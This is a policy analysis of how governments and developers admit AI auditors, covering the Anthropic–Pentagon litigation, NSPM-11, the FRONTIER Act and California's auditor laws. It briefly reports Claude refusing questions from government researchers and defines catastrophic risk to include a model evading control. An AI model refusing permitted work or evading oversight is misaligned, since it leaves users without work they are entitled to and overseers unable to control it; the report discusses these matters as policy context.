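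In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim without a trial. She found that a supplier that openly insists on contract terms is not an "adversary" who may "sabotage" a system. The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. It never explained why milder measures would not work, and its risk assessment came from Michael, although the rules assigned that task to the under secretary for intelligence. Lin concluded that the stated reasons were a pretext and that the government was punishing Anthropic for criticising its views, in breach of the First Amendment. The evidence included an email in which Michael told Anthropic, the day after the designation, that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

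The D.C. Circuit majority read the statute before it, FASCSA, more broadly. The law covers anyone who may "otherwise manipulate" a product, and the judges held that manipulation doesn't require a bad motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes them as saying the test is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions about the other law.

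The two courts still disagree about what happened. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the appeals court attributed the exclusion to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and saw no link to its public advocacy. The appeals court also found that the Pentagon's failure to follow the procedures required before an exclusion was harmless, while Judge Lin found the procedural failures in her case serious. A firm can win or lose on almost the same record depending on which statute the government cites. The government can cite both, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that it needed to win under only one.

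The outcome is a partial ban on Anthropic's products. The Pentagon has stopped using them, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*, and may make its contractors stop using them in defence work. Civilian agencies may still buy them because the California injunction blocks the wider ban. Four days after the appeals ruling, Anthropic signed the White House accord alongside the president.

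On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

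### The case for each side

The Pentagon argues that a military cannot depend on a tool that may refuse to work. In his memorandum, Michael described Claude as a black box whose maker could alter its behaviour, and complained that Anthropic wanted to constrain the department beyond what the law requires. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the appeals court relied on two incidents, one in which Claude refused to answer questions from researchers at a government agency and another in which Anthropic claimed that a possible Pentagon operation would break its terms. The court found it reasonable to fear that such a refusal could lead to loss of life.

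The Pentagon's supporters add that exclusion need not be a punishment. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. The government also told the court that if it only stopped buying from Anthropic, Claude would remain inside contractors' products. Judge Lin replied that Michael had not raised this problem in his memorandum and that ordinary procurement rules already restrict subcontractors.

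Anthropic answers that it openly disclosed its limits and could not interfere with a deployed model. The government dropped its claim that the company had backdoor access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. The refusals at the health agency involved the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. In seeking a rehearing, the company argued that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

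Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting in the appeals court, would have limited the law to deliberate subversion by deceptive means. She warned that under the majority's definition a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the department finds unreasonable. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, makes a similar objection, though CCIA had filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

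The Pentagon's strongest claim is that it has the right to choose another supplier, which neither Anthropic nor Judge Lin disputed. Its worry about hidden behaviour is also reasonable, because testing can prove little about a model. But that worry applies to every developer, since all of them train their models to refuse some requests. If trained refusals are enough to make a supplier a risk, the Pentagon has grounds to exclude any developer it chooses.

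A government that licenses or designates AI auditors will need a power to remove them. Auditors are more exposed to abuse of that power than software suppliers are, because their job includes reporting things that officials and developers may not want to hear. In his announcement, Hegseth mocked Anthropic's "effective altruism", an association that had already made officials wary of AI evaluators. The power would be harder to abuse if officials could not write the assessment against a firm they were in dispute with, and if the firm saw the reasons before it lost its status.

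### NSPM-11 turns the dispute into policy

On 5 June 2026, while both cases were pending, President Trump signed a national security memorandum on AI. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) covers military, intelligence and other national security systems, but not most civilian purchasing. It requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that a mission depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.

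Section 3(b) requires agencies, to the extent the law allows, to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies, including those on which the company is only a subcontractor. Agency heads may grant waivers of up to a year where national security requires the relationship, and must report each one to the White House within 30 days. Breaking Defense mentions a reported exception of this kind at the National Security Agency.

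Besides covering control of the system, the policies require that AI be reliable and steerable, and that nobody develop or use it to censor speech or embed ideological bias. The memorandum does not define a pattern or state how many incidents make one. It gives companies no right to a hearing and no rights they could enforce in court.

Breaking Defense reads section 3(b) as aimed at any company that tries to restrict how the government uses its AI, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* reads it similarly. The text may be narrower. It forbids companies to have the *capability* to prevent use, and Judge Lin found that Anthropic's usage policy was only a contractual limit, which the company could not enforce by technical means. A refusal trained into the model fits the wording better than such a policy does. An agency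 could still rule out contractual limits by putting "any lawful use" into its contracts, and Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) expects the memorandum's policies to become contract requirements.

A company that loses a contract this way has some protection under ordinary contract law. It can contest a termination for default, which alleges that it failed to perform. A termination for convenience requires no fault, and the company normally recovers only its costs and a profit on the work already done. An agency can therefore terminate for convenience to avoid an argument about the "pattern".

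### California's order

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed Executive Order N-5-26 on 30 March 2026. It gave the state's general services and technology departments until 28 July to recommend new certifications for companies that sell AI to the state. According to Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026), vendors would attest to and explain their own policies. The certification would be a self-declaration, with no third party confirming that vendors do what they claim. It is separate from California's laws on AI auditors.

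The order also deals with federal blacklists. It directs state agencies to review federal procurement designations and to reform the state's contractor responsibility rules, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *California Issues Executive Order on Procurement* (2026). Bloomberg Government's opinion piece *California AI Order's Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up* says the state's chief information security officer could bypass a federal supply-chain finding. A company barred from Pentagon work could then still sell to California if it met the state's conditions.

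A Bloomberg Government opinion piece argues that vendors must meet the standard or lose a market they cannot afford to leave. Ropes & Gray, however, calls the order legally modest because it asks only for recommendations that the state *may* write into its contracts. Akin Gump's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) adds that the order lacks the force of law and does not tell agencies to re-examine existing contracts. The order's wording supports the law firms' more cautious reading, but a buyer as large as California can change suppliers' behaviour without a statute.

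The federal and state approaches could place conflicting demands on a supplier. The Pentagon excluded a company for keeping limits on how customers use its model, while California wants vendors to explain the policies they have. A developer could serve both with different versions and contracts, as Anthropic did when it gave defence customers looser terms than commercial ones. Smaller integrators may find it cheaper to choose one market.

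### Admission by the developers themselves

Developers run their own admission schemes and set the criteria as a matter of business policy. For integrators, the scheme is usually a partner programme, in which the developer trains and examines the integrator's staff and directs customers to the firms that qualify. Anthropic, for example, opened its Claude Partner Network in March 2026 with a technical certification for partners' staff. Such a certificate is evidence that engineers know the product, but only weak evidence that an integrator will warn a customer against buying it, since the developer that awards the certificate gains from the sale.

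Access to models with strong cyber abilities is more tightly restricted. In February 2026 OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber, under which users verify their identity before they can do security work that the safeguards might otherwise block. Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April to use its Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity, and later gave government partners access. According to news reports cited in Judge Lin's order, the National Security Agency and NASA were deploying Mythos in April, weeks after the president had told every agency to stop using Anthropic's products.

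Selective access is reasonable because a model that finds security holes for defenders can also find them for attackers. But the developer writes the access test, applies it and can change it. A refused firm can ask the developer to reconsider, but American law generally lets companies choose whom they deal with, so a court is unlikely to help unless the refusal breaks competition or discrimination law. A red-teamer that fails the vetting would struggle to test the model's most dangerous abilities, even if a government had approved the red-teamer for that work.

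## The case for licensing auditors: the FRONTIER Act model

AI developers can currently refuse access to a red-teamer that a government trusts, and can hire an auditor that no government has examined. A licensing law would require the largest developers to hire a licensed firm and give it access to their records. The most developed proposal of this kind is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) introduced on 23 July 2026.

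### From regulatory markets to a bill

The idea goes back to "regulatory markets", which Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at the University of Toronto, and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed for AI in April 2023. The government would set the objectives, and government-licensed private regulators would compete over how best to achieve them. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, connects the proposal to the FRONTIER Act and supports the bill.

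Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, argues for licensing on the grounds that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than law. Any tests Congress wrote into a statute would soon be out of date, he argues, but Congress could still specify the result it wants. Fathom favours one public standard, the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk, and would let verifiers keep improving their methods for checking it. Fathom takes no money from AI companies or other corporations, so it has less to gain from the scheme than a firm that would sell assessments under it.

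King adds that licences would draw in people such as former engineers from AI companies and veterans of the insurance industry. Their firms would build up track records, and developers would avoid the slow or incompetent ones. This competition could equally reward lenient verifiers, so the argument relies heavily on the licence, which a firm would lose for biased or shoddy work. To catch such work, the licensing office could compare every firm's reports and order second assessments.

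Anthropic, which would be subject to such a law, is more tentative. Its June policy framework (Anthropic, 2026) recommends requiring developers above a certain size to engage at least one qualified, independent evaluator. It asks governments only to explore licensing, partly because the company believes a mature field of independent evaluators does not yet exist, and it lists published standards, ratings and case-by-case review as other ways to judge who is qualified. The framework also warns of "evaluator shopping", in which developers seek the least demanding evaluator, and suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases. The FRONTIER Act adopts licensing but lets the developer choose the firm.

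Obernolte and Trahan first proposed a much larger package, the Great American AI Act, in a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages released on 4 June. It provided for independent verification organisations (IVOs) and would have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that develops tests for advanced AI, a role in overseeing them and $100 million a year. It would also have blocked some state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Within two weeks, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states had signed a letter opposing that provision, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

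The FRONTIER Act kept the verification scheme, dropped CAISI's role in it and narrowed the limits on states. King notes that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI had called the draft "net-negative as written" but described the new bill as the best AI safety bill anyone had introduced.

### Which developers need which audit

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers and requires an outside check only for the upper two. To enter a tier, a developer must pass both a revenue threshold and a spending threshold, measured over the previous three years.

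| Tier | Threshold | Outside check | Who may do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | None, but it must publish reports on new models and report serious incidents | n/a |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Annual audit of whether it followed its own safety framework | A competent third party, without a licence |
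| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | The annual audit, plus continuing assessment of whether its safeguards are adequate | For the assessment, a licensed IVO |

King points out two gaps. A research company could spend far more than $10 billion before earning anything and never reach the top tier. Officials may raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so a developer that learned to train a dangerous model with less computing power would escape the law altogether.

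The annual audit is the lighter check. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, and the auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with it. A catastrophic risk is the risk that more than 50 people are killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage is caused, in an incident where a model helps with a weapon, acts criminally without human oversight or evades control. King compares the audit to checking that a student's essay answers the question, which takes far less work than judging the argument. A developer could pass easily by writing a vague framework, although the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for its contents.

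The developer makes the first judgement about whether this auditor is competent, and no official approves the choice in advance. The bill requires "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the developer nor the auditor may hold a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. A developer that hires someone plainly unfit risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million a day, so in practice prosecutors and judges would settle what competence means.

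An IVO has to judge whether a model's safeguards are good enough, which the bill defines as mitigation that makes the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of each. Suppose an IVO expects a model to bring $100 billion in benefits and thinks a catastrophe would cost $2 trillion (both figures are invented). If it puts the chance of catastrophe at 1%, the expected harm is $20 billion and the model passes. At 10%, the expected harm is $200 billion and the model fails. Two careful assessors using today's methods could easily differ by that much.

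This weakens the claim that government would set the safety outcome. Congress would supply a formula, but the licensed firms would decide how to estimate its inputs unless the department's rules specified a method. The formula also allows a more useful model to carry more risk, which voters might not expect from a "safety" standard.

### One applicant, from plan to report

Take a hypothetical nonprofit with 40 staff that tests models for biological and cyber risks and wants to become an IVO. It applies to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official who would have 180 days after the bill became law to write the licensing rules. Its application has to include a plan that covers five things:

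- the benchmarks, technologies and methods it would use;
- how it would prescribe corrections and check that the developer made them;
- how it would keep its methods up to date;
- any subcontractors;
- the technical qualifications of the people doing the work.

The Under Secretary may grant the licence only after finding that the applicant "has demonstrated its independence from the artificial intelligence industry". The bill leaves most of this phrase's meaning to the rules, which must cover conflicts of interest, funding sources and the background of staff and leaders. A strict reading would exclude many of the former AI company engineers whom King hopes to attract. The nonprofit would also earn its fees from developers once it started work, so the rules would have to specify how an auditor can be funded by the industry and remain independent of it.

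The Under Secretary must also find that every element of the plan is adequate to ensure that the models the IVO assesses reach the required level of safety. No assessor can ensure this, because only the developer can change the model. Read literally, the test would let an unsympathetic official reject any applicant. Panels of experts on particular risks would advise on granting and revoking licences, but the bill does not require the Under Secretary to follow their advice.

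If the nonprofit gets its licence and a very large developer hires it, the developer must give it unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The bill doesn't protect employees who speak candidly to an IVO from retaliation. The nonprofit decides how often to report, but must do so at least every six months. It sends each report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer cannot quietly negotiate the findings down. Within 14 days the developer describes what it has done or will do about the recommendations, and the nonprofit has seven days to say whether it thinks that is enough. By day 30 the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

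These steps do not force the developer to carry out the recommendations. The licensing rules must include circumstances in which corrective action is compulsory, but the bill does not name any. The strongest measure, suspension, is available only in an emergency. If the nonprofit determines that a model falls short in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, initially for up to 45 days. The 72 hours run from the nonprofit's own determination, so a hesitant assessor could delay the referral by continuing to investigate. Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

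A firm without a licence may also take part as a subcontractor. An IVO can hire specialists for parts of an assessment, but they must meet the same rules on qualifications, conflicts and confidentiality, and the IVO remains responsible for the whole report. The nonprofit could therefore do biological testing for a larger licensed firm without paying to apply for a licence. But the larger firm would decide whether to use it, and might not want a subcontractor whose findings upset the client.

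### When a verified model falls short

The bill requires the Under Secretary to revoke a licence on any of six findings. Five concern the IVO's own conduct or condition: a misleading plan, a serious departure from the plan, lost independence, obsolete methods and a breach of its statutory duties. The other finding is that models the IVO verified fail, or have failed, to reach the required level of safety. To keep its licence in that case, the IVO must prove that it identified the fault in a report and recommended adequate corrections. It must also prove that the shortfall resulted from the developer's failure to make those corrections, and not from any deficiency in the IVO's work.

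Fathom praises this as accountability for how verifiers' work holds up in practice. Another clause, which protects IVOs from lawsuits, strengthens the case for strictness. If a model that a licensed IVO assessed causes a catastrophe, victims cannot sue the IVO unless they can prove wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. The bill's civil penalties apply to developers, not IVOs. Revocation is therefore almost the only sanction for careless work, and without the revocation clause a licensed firm could be wrong repeatedly with few consequences.

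But the clause applies whether or not the IVO was careless. A firm that used the best available methods and missed a danger that nobody could have found would lose its licence, just like a firm that never looked. A finding that the safeguards were inadequate is enough, even if no disaster has happened. The firms that do the most work would also be the most likely to lose their licences. Suppose that each clean report has a 2% chance of later proving wrong and that the errors are independent. An IVO that issues two clean reports a year for one developer would have an 18% chance of losing its licence within five years. An IVO that does the same for four developers would have a 55% chance.

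Whether licensing makes IVOs more candid depends on how often shortfalls come to light. Suppose an IVO's licence is worth $50 million in future earnings, a client is worth $10 million, and reporting a possible fault carries a 20% chance of losing the client. Reporting then costs the IVO $2 million on average. If every shortfall came to light and led to the loss of the licence, the IVO would do better to report any fault with more than a 4% chance of being real. If only one shortfall in ten came to light, that threshold would rise to 40%.

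A low threshold may be reasonable when the possible harm is mass death, since most people would want to hear about a 5% chance of it. But reports could fill with defensive warnings that make the serious ones harder to notice. IVOs would also have reason to recommend heavier corrections than they believed necessary, because an IVO would lose its licence if a developer carried out a modest recommendation and still fell short, but not if the developer ignored a drastic one.

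The clause also discourages an IVO from admitting its own mistakes. The bill requires a supplemental report within seven days once an IVO determines that an earlier clean finding is no longer valid. But if the fault was there all along, the developer fell short because the IVO missed it, not because the developer refused to act on advice. The IVO probably could not meet the second condition, so an honest correction could end its business. Most of this problem would go away if the test were whether the IVO's work was sound when it was done, with automatic revocation kept for firms that hide what they know. The Under Secretary could not easily make this change by rule, because the bill makes revocation compulsory.

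These terms would also affect who applies. A big accounting or consulting firm could run an IVO as a sideline and survive losing the licence, though the publicity might hurt its other work. The hypothetical nonprofit might not survive, and would have to weigh that risk against the chance to examine models from the inside. Firms with no reputation to protect would risk the least, particularly because the bill sets no waiting period before a disqualified IVO's owners can reapply. The independence test, which does not measure skill, would have to keep such firms out.

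### Unsettled science, politics and the states

Critics doubt that there is enough science to base licenses on. At a panel on 1 December, Matt Schruers, head of the trade association CCIA, argued that lawmakers must first define what an AI audit would measure and against which standards (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He suggested starting from the work of established standards bodies.

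Supporters reply that because the science is unsettled, the law should license organisations instead of prescribing tests. This argument holds for some of the licensing criteria. Officials can judge today whether an applicant has qualified staff, keeps secrets safe and has no stake in its clients. But the bill also requires them to find which methods "ensure" adequate safety, and they cannot yet do that. Competition would not solve this problem, since it improves methods only when someone can tell which ones work. King would therefore publicly fund CAISI to supply methods everyone trusts. The Great American AI Act authorised such funding, but the FRONTIER Act does not.

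Political control of licences is the more serious objection. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary, and the bill provides neither a fixed term nor protection from dismissal. Officials have already distrusted evaluators because of their ties to effective altruism, and a vague test of "independence" would give them a lawful way to refuse such groups. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) records that on 12 June the Commerce Department required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two of its models, one day after the company's chief executive published a long essay on AI policy. The timing does not show a motive, but it might make auditors that depend on the department for their licences more cautious.

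An administration could also favour the industry by licensing lenient audit firms. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that President Trump has encouraged "self-policing".

The bill's safeguards against abuse mainly protect developers. An emergency order needs a written basis, and the developer can get a quick hearing where the Secretary must justify the order. The bill also makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. IVOs get no comparable hearing when they lose a licence. General administrative law normally gives a licensee written notice and a chance to correct the problem first, but it makes an exception where public safety requires one, and almost any dispute about AI could qualify. Extending the developers' protections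 to IVOs would answer much of the objection, though a hostile official could still refuse to license applicants.

Opponents also object that the bill would displace state laws. Section 9 would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure of catastrophic risks, third-party auditing and incident reporting. Despite the word "new", the clause appears to cover laws already enacted, since Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* names laws from California, New York and Illinois as examples of its targets. Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie notes that the audits Illinois requires begin in 2028, so Congress could cancel the first state audit mandate before anyone carried out an audit under it.

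Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, objected that the earlier draft would replace "a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. King answers that several sets of state rules would duplicate paperwork or contradict one another, and that the FRONTIER Act leaves states free to regulate how people use AI. Anthropic seems right that Congress should override state law only with a federal regime at least as strong as the most demanding measures in the company's own framework. The July bill does not meet this condition, because it lets developers shop for evaluators and contains no whistleblower protection.

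Trahan has since conceded much of this. On 19 November she published an outline that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The change protects the states but gives developers less reason to support the bill. It could also cause disputes, particularly about auditors, because state qualifications that differed from the federal ones would not be clearly more or less protective.

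### The bill in December 2026

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House sent H.R. 9925 to two committees on the day it was introduced. Its sponsors have since divided, and Trahan's revised version does not have Obernolte's name on it, although she has said that they are still talking. Her version would expand incident reporting and add audits of the use of AI systems to build new models, according to Politico's account in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). H.R. 9925 will expire with the current Congress on 3 January 2027, so supporters will have to reintroduce it.

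*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) rates two rival bills as stronger than the FRONTIER Act. The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would also use IVOs but would require government approval before a developer could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would place government evaluators inside the companies, so it would not depend on licensed private firms. Its main weakness is that most of its measures would not start for 18 months. Anthropic would also like a government agency to be able to do the evaluators' work eventually. Licensing private firms may therefore be a step towards direct government testing, though a government that struggles to hire experts could need those firms for a long time.

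The new Congress will be friendlier to all three bills. Lau and colleagues put the Democrats' majorities at no less than 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so a united Democratic party would still need four Republican senators. Overriding a presidential veto would take 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 30 in the House. Obernolte's support therefore still matters, even though his party has lost its majority. At the panel on 1 December, two of the three speakers doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year.

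## The case for registration and voluntary designation: California and Illinois

While Congress debates licensing auditors, Illinois and California have passed laws that let them work without a licence. On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. On 9 September California's governor signed AB 1405, which sets up a public register of AI auditors, and SB 813, which lets the state designate expert auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs).

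Supporters of registration and voluntary designation accept that nobody yet knows the best way to assess an advanced model. A licensing office has to judge methods anyway, because a firm cannot work until the office has approved its plan. A state can already keep a register of who each firm is, which standards it applies and who can complain about it. As methods improve, firms can earn a separate, voluntary mark of expertise. If officials choose a bad criterion for the mark, a good firm loses the mark but can still work.

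A register also gives officials less power to misuse than a licence would, because applicants only have to supply information and officials have few grounds to refuse them. California's agency can remove a registered auditor, but only after giving written notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal.

The third argument is that registration makes later audit mandates easier to pass. In July the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) listed several California bills that had begun with an audit requirement and lost it, including the state's 2025 law on frontier developers. Four business groups had told legislators that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" and lacked professional standards. The committee concluded that the main obstacle was a lack of rules on who may audit and how, not a lack of interest in audits. That conclusion may be too generous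 to the business groups, whose letter opposed AB 1405 itself. The Senate's last analysis of the bill, in August 2026, still listed all four as opponents.

### California's register of auditors

AB 1405 gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2029 to open the register. From that date nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

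The hypothetical 40-person nonprofit that wanted a federal licence would find registration much easier. It would supply its name and contact details, a list of the California laws under which it audits, any certifications it holds and a description of up to 500 words. It would also file a standard operating procedure that names the standards it applies and explains the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. It would pay a yearly fee and receive a number, and nobody would examine its staff or test its methods.

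The agency must state on its website that registration is not an endorsement. But auditors must also display their registration numbers in all advertising for covered audits, and customers could easily mistake the numbers for proof of approval.

A covered audit is one that assesses controls, processes or systems "necessary for compliance with state law". California already makes large frontier developers publish a safety framework and follow it, so a developer that voluntarily hires a firm to check its compliance would need a registered one. A test of whether a model can help design a pathogen probably falls outside the definition, since it measures the model and not a control. It is less clear whether the law covers a red-teamer who attacks the safeguards that a framework promises. The agency can settle this by regulation and should do so before 2029, because an unregistered red-teamer who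 wrongly assumed the law did not apply would be selling audits unlawfully.

Most of the law's requirements apply after registration. An auditor may not have interests that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, though its fee does not count as such an interest. It may not audit anything it materially designed or operated for the client. The people it assigns to an audit must together have the skills required, so competence is a continuing duty rather than a condition of registration.

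The audit report must describe the scope, the results and any material gaps in the evidence or access that the auditor had. An auditor given too little time with a model would therefore have to record what it left out. But the law requires the auditor to give the report only to the audited company, so outsiders will often be unable to read it, although they will be able to look up the auditor.

This weakens enforcement, which starts with complaints. Anyone can report misconduct through the agency's website, and the agency may then investigate, remove the auditor or refer the case to the attorney general. Complaints work well when customers notice bad service, but a developer has little reason to complain about a lenient audit. Useful complaints are most likely to come from the auditor's own staff. The law forbids auditors to stop employees from reporting violations or to retaliate against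 those who do.

Licensed accountants must register too. The law treats them as meeting its rules on reports and independence if they follow their profession's standards, and it leaves investigations of them to the California Board of Accountancy. This spares accounting firms a second set of rules, but it may favour them over specialist evaluators.

Fees could become the main barrier to entry. Before the final amendments, the agency estimated that the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If fees covered the whole cost, each firm would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year if 50 registered, or $10,000 to $20,000 if 500 did. The law caps fees at the reasonable cost of running the scheme but does not require them to cover it, so the legislature could pay part of the cost, and probably should while the field is small.

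### What changed between the 2025 bill and the law

The Assembly passed an earlier version of AB 1405 in June 2025, and the bill then stalled in the Senate. CalMatters shows the July 2025 wording alongside the final text, which is stricter in some places and looser in others.

| Subject | July 2025 text | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2029 |
| Audits covered | Audits that a state statute requires | Audits of controls needed to comply with state law, even if no statute requires the audit |
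| Auditor joining the audited company | Banned for 12 months after the audit | Banned only while the person is taking part in the audit |
| Auditor who used to work there | No audit if the company employed the auditor in the previous 12 months | The firm may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility there for the subject of the audit |
| Published method | Enough detail for a third party to judge whether audits follow recognised standards | The standards applied, and the basis for any claims of accuracy |
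| Confidential information | Disclosure only with consent or in listed cases | No rule |
| Misconduct | Agency keeps reports and shares them with other agencies | Agency may also investigate, remove the auditor and refer the case for enforcement |

The looser rule on changing jobs is the most worrying change. The 2025 text barred auditors from joining a developer for a year after auditing it, but the final law lets them start negotiating for a job the day after the audit ends. Although the law bans seeking a job during the audit, an auditor who hopes for an offer still has a reason to be agreeable, and a regulator cannot detect that hope.

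The old rule had drawbacks too. It needed an exception from California's general law against restraints on changing jobs, and it might have discouraged good engineers from becoming auditors in a field where AI companies are the main alternative employers. A compromise would have been to apply the 12-month wait only to the people who led the audit or signed the report.

The new limit on former employees is easier to defend. It lets an audit firm use someone who recently worked in an unrelated part of the audited company, but not an engineer who ran the controls under review. The old wording also left unclear whether one recent employee disqualified the whole firm.

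The change to what auditors must publish about their methods works against the purpose of registration, because outsiders need enough information to test those methods if the state will not. A 2024 report from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, said that evaluators with no agreed standards to follow should show their work so that others can evaluate them. The Senate's analysis of AB 1405 quotes this passage. A firm can satisfy the final law by naming a standard and saying little about how it applies it, though the state agency could ask for more by regulation.

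### SB 813, from legal immunity to a voluntary mark

In March 2025 Senator Jerry McNerney replaced the text of an unrelated bill, SB 813, with a plan for private "multistakeholder regulatory organisations". The attorney general would designate these organisations, and they would certify AI models and applications. If a certified product injured someone, its certificate would be a complete defence in court unless the defendant had acted intentionally.

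The Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) described this as near-total immunity. It gave the example of a company that buys certified self-driving software, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway, where one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could sue neither the company nor the developer. The committee also warned that certifiers competing for clients would have a reason to lower their standards.

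Fathom, which sponsored the bill, told the committee that only a handful of organisations, including itself, were likely to qualify. It therefore stood to gain a powerful position from its own proposal. A coalition of consumer and children's groups objected that the bill appeared to require the attorney general to designate at least one organisation even if none was good enough.

The committee's amendments replaced the complete defence with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a court could set aside on contrary evidence. The bill then stalled. When it reached the Assembly committee in June 2026, it offered certified developers no legal protection and proposed a new state body instead.

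That body was to be a seven-member California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission, with seats for AI businesses, academia, civil society, workers, the accountancy board and the attorney general. It would have written standards at two levels. Any registered auditor could have checked a system against the minimum level, which covered compliance with state law. IVOs would have judged whether a system substantially exceeded that minimum.

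The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have the expertise to oversee standards for medicine, finance, transport and everything else that uses AI. The Assembly's analysts expected the commission to cost the state tens of millions of dollars. The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, thought a standing body was the bill's best feature because it could update standards faster than a legislature could. In August 2026 the legislature removed the commission and the two levels, according to the amendments in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

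The final law gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them, but sets no date for the first designation. The statute leaves applicants to propose their own benchmarks and methods. The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess a model's risks, has enough technical staff, manages conflicts of interest and is free of control by the companies it assesses.

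An IVO may accept payment at "reasonable market rates" from the company it assesses, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the results, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). This rules out a bonus for a clean report, though a developer could still give next year's work to a more lenient IVO, which probably puts more pressure on IVOs than a bonus would.

The law does not require any company to hire an IVO or undergo a covered audit. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The Consumer Attorneys of California argued in 2025 that courts could already consider whether a company met good standards, so this clause may add little to existing law.

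The loss of legal protection greatly reduces a developer's reason to seek assessment. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer sees a 10% chance of a $200 million lawsuit and a 50% chance of losing it, for an expected cost of $10 million. The original bill would have removed nearly all of that cost for a certified product. A presumption that cut the chance of losing to 40% would have saved $2 million. If evidence of an audit cuts it only to 48%, the saving is $400,000. A developer offered a $1 million assessment would buy it under the first two versions but not the third, unless it had another reason to.

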